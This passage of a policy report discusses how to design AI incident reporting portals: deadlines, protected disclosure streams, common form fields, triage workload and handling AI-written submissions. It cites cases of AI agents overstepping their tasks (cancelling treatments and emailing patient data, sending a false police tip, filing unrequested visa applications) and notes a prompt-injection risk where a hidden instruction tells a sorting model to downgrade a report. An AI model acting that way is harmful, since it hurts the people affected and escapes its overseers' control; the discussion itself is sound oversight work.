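| Protected investigation | The company discloses specified evidence but can keep its internal response confidential | The specified evidence and all earlier decisions | Courts and legislators must define what the protection covers |

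A time limit would need a carefully chosen starting point. Under the terms Reynard sets out, the ten days ran from the violation, which suited pilots who knew at once that something had gone wrong. The FAA's later terms also let them run from when the person became aware of the violation, or should have become aware. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after it noticed its model's false tip, so it would have missed a ten-day limit that ran from the event but met one that ran from discovery. Yet a limit that ran only from discovery would not penalize a developer for failing to look. The FAA's "should have" test addresses this, but an AI law would need to say when a developer should have noticed. One solution would be to offer the waiver only to developers that keep their logs and search them regularly.

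The choice of recipient also depends on who is reporting. An engineer who wants to expose an employer may prefer an enforcer, such as the New York attorney general, whose portal for AI workers opened in 2026, but one who wants to admit a mistake probably would not. European governments say that companies trust their national CSIRTs because those teams help victims. Among the current American recipients of AI reports, NIST comes closest to NASA's position, because it sets standards and has no general power to punish developers. But the federal guidance names it alongside CISA and the NSA, which is an intelligence agency.

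Some proposals rely on money or voluntary exchange instead of immunity. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. It also suggests safe harbours if the scheme is written into law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from an industry body, treats the continuous exchange of safety lessons as separate from formal reports to government. This separation would suit developers, who could then decide which lessons to share.

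The most practical design for a unified portal is probably one entrance with two streams, each taking a separately written account. The first account would be short and mandatory for serious incidents, and would go to every authority entitled to it. It would cover what happened, when, which system was involved and who was harmed. The second would explain why it happened, and the law would bar regulators and courts from using it against the reporter. Near misses could go into the protected stream alone. The portal would have to show reporters who will read each answer before they start typing. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) doesn't protect accident reports, and it can't restore protection to someone who didn't realise that their report described an accident.

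Investigators could still obtain the underlying evidence under this design, so it would not remove a company's fear of lawsuits. It would only ensure that explaining an incident left the company no worse off. Pilots began to rely on a similar promise as soon as NASA received the reports, but a year earlier most aviation organisations had opposed a scheme run by the FAA, the aviation regulator. An AI portal run by a regulator might meet the same distrust.

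## What should a shared form ask, and who should sort the reports?

A good form first asks only for what someone needs to act, and leaves the rest for later. Suppose a cancer clinic uses an AI agent to manage appointments. One weekend the agent mistakes 60 treatments for duplicate bookings, cancels them, and emails the list of patients to an outside address. The clinic's manager, who finds out at 8 a.m. on Monday, has 60 patients to call and doesn't know whose model the agent runs on or which laws apply.

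### From first notice to closure

The portal should first ask whether an AI system was involved, whether it harmed anyone or could have, and whether the danger is over. If it isn't, the page should show a telephone number staffed day and night. These questions could help people decide whether to report, as staff do on Britain's breach line, where about a third of callers decided they had nothing to report. The portal should still accept voluntary reports of events that fall below every legal threshold.

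A short first notice comes next, and the EU's platform for the Cyber Resilience Act provides a working example. ENISA's (2026) field-by-field guide lists 27 fields for a severe incident report, but manufacturers must complete only nine within 24 hours. These include a summary, the product and its version, whether anyone suspects a malicious act, and when the manufacturer learned of the incident. Five more become compulsory at 72 hours and another four, including the root cause, in the final report. Two of these 18 compulsory fields apply only if the manufacturer has the information.

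Later reports should build on the first one. The platform copies each answer into the next stage, where the manufacturer can change it. The European Union's DORA template for financial firms also lets a firm reclassify a major incident as non-major. A company that can correct or downgrade a report has less reason to wait for certainty, as OpenAI did for 29 days after it documented the Medicare breach.

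The clinic's manager should receive a case number at once and pass it to the agent's supplier, which can then add technical details to the same case. On ENISA's platform, a manufacturer can have up to 21 representatives, who can all update its reports but can't see each other's drafts. If one falls ill before filing, a colleague has to start again.

The portal should route reports to the right recipients. ENISA leaves this to manufacturers, and if one picks the wrong national CSIRT, the notification may become invalid and the manufacturer has to resubmit it, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A clinic manager is even less likely to choose correctly. An AI portal could use the answers about place, sector and harm to select the recipients. A misdirected report should keep its original filing time.

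A clinic, its supplier and a patient may all report the same event. Staff should link these reports and keep all three. Since software misses many duplicates, the form should ask whether anyone else has reported the event.

An official then assesses how urgent the case is and whether other countries need to know. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that no operational criteria exist for the second decision, and proposes a common framework that would leave each country free to choose its own response. In the clinic's case, the official might first check whether the same agent manages appointments abroad.

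Finally, the manager should hear which authority took the case and what it did. Some health workers said that one reason they didn't report drug reactions was that they got too little feedback, and an automatic receipt alone would not resolve that complaint.

### What the existing templates leave out

Drug regulators accept a report as valid if it has four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. A patient's initials or age can be enough to count as identifiable. The table compares this minimum with three newer templates. The draft for Article 73, the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems, comes from the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025).

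| Fact | Valid drug report | OECD framework | Article 73 draft | Cyber Resilience Act platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is reporting | Required | Required | Asked | Required |
| Who was harmed | Required | Optional | Number of users affected | In the final report |
| Product | Required | Optional | Asked | Required |
| Version | Not required | Optional | Asked | Required |
| What happened | Required | Required | Asked | Required |
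| Date of the event | Not required | Optional | Asked | Optional |
| Other reports of the event | Not required | Not asked | Asked | Not asked |
| Logs | Not required | Only as "supporting material" | Not asked | Not asked |
| What the system was allowed to do | Not required | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Human oversight | Not required | Optional, as a level of autonomy | Not asked | Not asked |

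The OECD's seven mandatory items, set out by Perset and colleagues, are a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report could therefore meet these requirements without giving the date, the country or the name of the system, and officials would struggle to route it or match it with other reports. A bystander with no supporting material could not complete the form.

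ENISA's form requires the date when the manufacturer became aware of an incident, but not the date when it happened. The first date is enough to check whether the manufacturer reported on time. But recording only that date would leave out most of the delay in cases like Medicare and Philadelphia, where developers took weeks to notice what their models had done.

The EU also has common templates for NIS2 reports, which national governments, the Commission and ENISA agreed on 26 May 2026. The Commission plans to make them mandatory, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray's *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates* (2026) cautions that the level of detail was not yet known and that the templates standardise the content of reports but not how companies file them. For example, a company with no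 main EU office may have to send a data breach notification to as many as 16 state authorities in Germany alone.

Most of these forms omit or only partly cover four facts about AI. One is the version of the underlying model. The Article 73 draft has fields for software and firmware versions and a batch number, as a medical device form would. But a company could fill in all of these without naming the general-purpose model inside its product, which another developer may have updated the week before.

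The Article 73 draft also has no question about whether logs exist or whether anyone has stopped their routine deletion. Permissions matter because an agent that can only read a calendar could not have cancelled 60 treatments. The OECD's question on human oversight covers the system's maximum autonomy, which may differ from what happened that weekend. An agent may officially need a person's approval while that person approves everything without looking.

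The Commission's separate template for general-purpose models comes closer. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (2025), developers must describe the chain of events, the available evidence, the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They must also keep the documentation for at least five years. However, the template has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so an official could mistake an early guess for a conclusion.

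### A common core with modules

A shared form could ask everyone the same ten questions:

- What happened, in your own words?
- When did it happen, and when did you find out?
- Where did it happen?
- Which product was it, and which model and version did it use?
- Who or what did it harm, or could it have harmed?
- What was the system allowed to do, such as send emails, spend money or change records?
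- Did a person approve the action, watch it happen or find out afterwards?
- Do logs or screenshots exist, and who has them?
- What is your connection to the system, and how can an official reach you?
- Has anyone else reported this, and do you have a case number?

The form needs to require answers only about the product, what happened and the harm. "I don't know" should be an acceptable answer to the other questions, and members of the public should be able to leave out their contact details. Unlike a drug report, an AI report should not require a victim, because nobody is harmed in a near miss.

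The answers would then open modules for the laws that might apply. Each answer would also need a fixed electronic field, like those in the E2B format for drug safety reports, so that authorities could exchange reports.

| Module | Who would see it | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Registration number, class of serious incident, likely cause, review of the risk assessment |
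| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Chain of events, inputs and outputs, failed safeguards, related near misses |
| NIS2 | Organisation with a significant cyber incident | Suspected malicious act, effects in other countries, traces of the attack |
| GDPR | Organisation that lost control of personal data | Number and type of people and records, likely consequences, measures taken, contact person |
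| California, New York and Illinois | Frontier developer | Why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
| US federal practices | Organisation training or testing agents | The agent's instructions, and the control it broke |

The clinic's manager would answer the core questions and the GDPR module, and perhaps the NIS2 one if the clinic is large enough. A fuller analysis of the causes could go into a protected stream.

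This design would not remove legal differences. If two laws define the same harm differently, the portal still has to either ask about it twice or use the broader definition and leave officials to sort the reports. Using the broader definition is easier for the reporter, but it sends the authority more reports below its threshold.

### How long should the form be?

In June 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published a draft template for breach notifications. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts 125 questions in it. DOT Europe (2026), a trade association for internet companies, counts close to 100 fields, compared with the four elements that the GDPR requires. DOT Europe also says that the forms recommended in France, Spain and Ireland are about a third as long.

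These counts overstate what any one company would see. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026) is mainly meant for an online tool that asks for some information only when necessary and offers ready-made answers and tips. The objections were also predictions, since companies were commenting on a draft that nobody had yet been required to fill in.

The order of the questions may matter as much as their number. In *Comments on the EDPB Template*, Craddock (2026) complains that the draft separates questions about the nature of an incident from those about its likely consequences, although companies collect this information together.

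Experience with other forms suggests asking a few well-chosen questions. Most consumers who used Denmark's simple online form for drug reactions submitted well-documented reports, while even some regulated financial firms gave careless answers on DORA's longer template. This comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because the reporters and subjects also differed. A portal could test that effect by randomly assigning visitors a 10-question or 30-question form, then comparing how many finish and how many of the same key facts they supply.

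A shared form should ask for a description in the reporter's own words before it shows a list of categories, so that the list doesn't influence how the reporter sees the event. Perset and colleagues prefer fixed choices where possible because they make reports easier to compare. But a list written in 2026 cannot include a failure that nobody has seen yet, and the reporter's description may be the only sign of it.

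### The cost of more reports

Suppose an authority receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 100 are urgent. Its first check flags 90% of the urgent reports and, by mistake, 5% of the others. A new portal then brings in 20,000 more reports, all routine. The staff hours below are based on five minutes to read each report and two hours to look into each flagged one.

| | 10,000 reports | 30,000 reports |
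|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Routine reports flagged | 495 | 1,495 |
| All flags | 585 | 1,585 |
| Share of flags that are urgent | 15.4% | 5.7% |
| Staff hours | 2,003 | 5,670 |

The authority finds the same 90 emergencies, but it needs 3.5 full-time staff instead of 1.3, assuming each works 1,600 hours a year. Staff have to open about 18 flags to find one emergency, up from six or seven, and may start to skim.

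If the authority can't hire, it can raise the threshold for a flag. To keep the number of false flags at 495, it would have to flag only 1.7% of routine reports instead of 5%. That threshold would probably miss more emergencies. If it caught 75 instead of 90, another 15 emergencies would wait in the ordinary queue.

A quick second check may be a better compromise. Suppose someone spends ten minutes on each of the 1,585 flags, keeps 90% of the urgent ones and dismisses 80% of the others. That leaves 380 flags, 21% of them urgent, and cuts the total work to about 3,500 hours, but it also means missing nine more emergencies.

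The authority would also struggle to learn what it had missed. Of 10,000 reports, the first check would leave 9,415 unflagged, including ten urgent ones. If staff reread 500 of the unflagged reports at random, they would find an average of about 0.5 urgent ones. The authority would have another chance to catch missed emergencies if it let reporters challenge the priority of their case and raised a case's priority when similar reports arrived.

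Responding quickly to urgent reports adds a separate staffing cost. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or five to six full-time staff, which is more than all the sorting in the larger example. A new AI authority could instead hand urgent cases to an existing 24-hour centre, provided the reports reach it. Services Australia already had such a centre, but OpenAI's email about Medicare sat unread in another inbox.

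### When machines write the reports

Machine-written submissions have already flooded open channels. The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. During 2025 they received so many worthless AI-written reports that fewer than one in 20 submissions described a real flaw, and they ended the payments at the start of 2026.

The maintainers had tried gentler measures. According to the Linux news site LWN, they asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. They also banned users, but those users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough.

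By April the worthless reports had largely disappeared. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025 and that 15% to 16% of them described real flaws. Twice the volume at three times the success rate would mean about six times as many real flaws to deal with. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money, but improvements in AI tools may also explain part of the change.

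In one respect, the better reports were harder on the maintainers, who could not dismiss them quickly. By May, Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day, typically long and detailed, and spending almost every working day on them (Stenberg, 2026). Willison's *The pressure* (2026) describes these as credible reports written with AI's help. The project then stopped accepting security reports from 1 July to 3 August (Pinggy, *curl's Summer of Bliss*, 2026). A public authority could not stop accepting reports for five weeks if its reporters faced legal deadlines.

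An AI portal should expect the same pressure, and some reports may come from agents that nobody told to file them. Anthropic's models have already sent a false tip to the police and 20 visa applications to the State Department. Rejecting every machine-written report would be a mistake, since a nurse may reasonably ask a chatbot to help write an accurate one. The portal would do better to ask for something an official can check, such as a log extract or the steps that reproduce the failure, and to limit how many reports an unverified account can file. ENISA's platform sets that limit at 20 per manufacturer.

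### One intake or a federation

Existing agencies could share the work. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Georgetown think tank CSET, proposes a "federated" system. One national authority would set minimum requirements for reports, and agencies and private organisations would adapt them to their own fields. A bank would still report a faulty chatbot to its banking regulator, and a hospital would report a faulty scanner to a health regulator, but both reports would contain the same basic facts.

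Dixon and Frase base their case partly on American healthcare, where a national organisation drew up a list of serious medical events. States adopted the list differently, which made their figures hard to combine. This supports a common standard, but it also shows a risk of federation, because the states had all started from the same list. An AI standard would need a core that agencies could add to but not change.

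| | Federated system | One central intake |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Has to know which agency to tell | Needs only one address |
| Sorting | Specialists read reports from their own field | Generalists sort first, then pass reports on |
| Events outside any agency's field | Easy to lose | Someone has to take them |
| Events across several fields | May need several filings | One filing |
| Flood or outage | Usually affects one agency | Affects everyone |

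Under DORA, national supervisors collect reports from financial firms on a common template, which shows that federated reporting can work. But every bank knows its supervisor, while the owner of an Ohio shop whose AI agent deleted the accounts has no equivalent authority to report to.

Agencies that already receive reports could keep their own channels and use the shared form's core questions, while a small central desk takes reports from people who don't know where to send them. Staff at the desk would decide only who should receive a report and whether it can wait. A specialist at the receiving agency would judge how serious the incident was, since a generalist might not know that a cancelled chemotherapy session can be more dangerous than a cancelled scan.

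### Separate entrances

Companies and the public need different ways to submit reports, even if the reports end up in the same system. Wei and Heim describe two models. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs three reporting systems for different kinds of nuclear facility, while the FDA's MedWatch is one system with several forms.

Separate entrances also make sorting easier. Suppose that 2,000 of the 30,000 reports above come from companies, including 80 of the 100 emergencies. The same first check would flag 168 company reports, 43% of them urgent, and 1,417 public reports, only 1.3% of them urgent. Staff could deal with the company flags within the hour and run a quick second check on the public ones. They should not ignore the public queue, because its 18 flagged emergencies may include some that a company has kept quiet about.

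ENISA's platform is not yet open to the public. A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product has to contact a national CSIRT instead, and a report filed on the platform may be marked invalid. ENISA plans to add voluntary reporting but has given no date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to the law. The platform is also available only in English and requires a personal account with two-step login. Manufacturers may tolerate these conditions, but they would turn away many people harmed by a chatbot. Dixon and Frase recommend involving the communities most harmed by biased AI systems in the design of public reporting.

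Identity checks don't have to delay a company's report. ENISA lets a manufacturer's representative file while the CSIRT is still checking their connection to the company. An AI portal could do the same and show officials which reports came from unverified senders.

### Security and outages

Logs are useful evidence, but they can contain patients' details, passwords and instructions for repeating an attack. The central desk doesn't need them to route a report, so it could record that they exist and leave the responsible authority to collect them through a secure channel. If an AI model helps sort the reports, an attacker could hide an instruction in one telling the model to treat the report as routine. The model should therefore be able to raise a report's priority but not close the case.

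When ENISA's platform goes down, manufacturers must wait to file until it returns, though they can warn their CSIRT directly in the meantime. Ireland has set up an emergency email address, but according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the CSIRT will accept emails only after ENISA has officially declared the platform offline. A company locked out while the platform works for everyone else could not use the address. In both cases, the manufacturer must still file on the platform later to meet its legal duty.

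Software faults can also affect deadlines without causing an outage. ENISA's platform currently shows the 72-hour report as due 48 hours after the first warning, which is correct only if the manufacturer takes the full 24 hours to send that warning. If it sends the warning two hours after discovering an incident, the deadline shown is 22 hours too early. ENISA plans to fix this.

An AI law could avoid most of these problems by counting a phone call or email to any listed authority as the first notice. The authority would reply with a case number, and the reporter could complete the form once the portal was working again.
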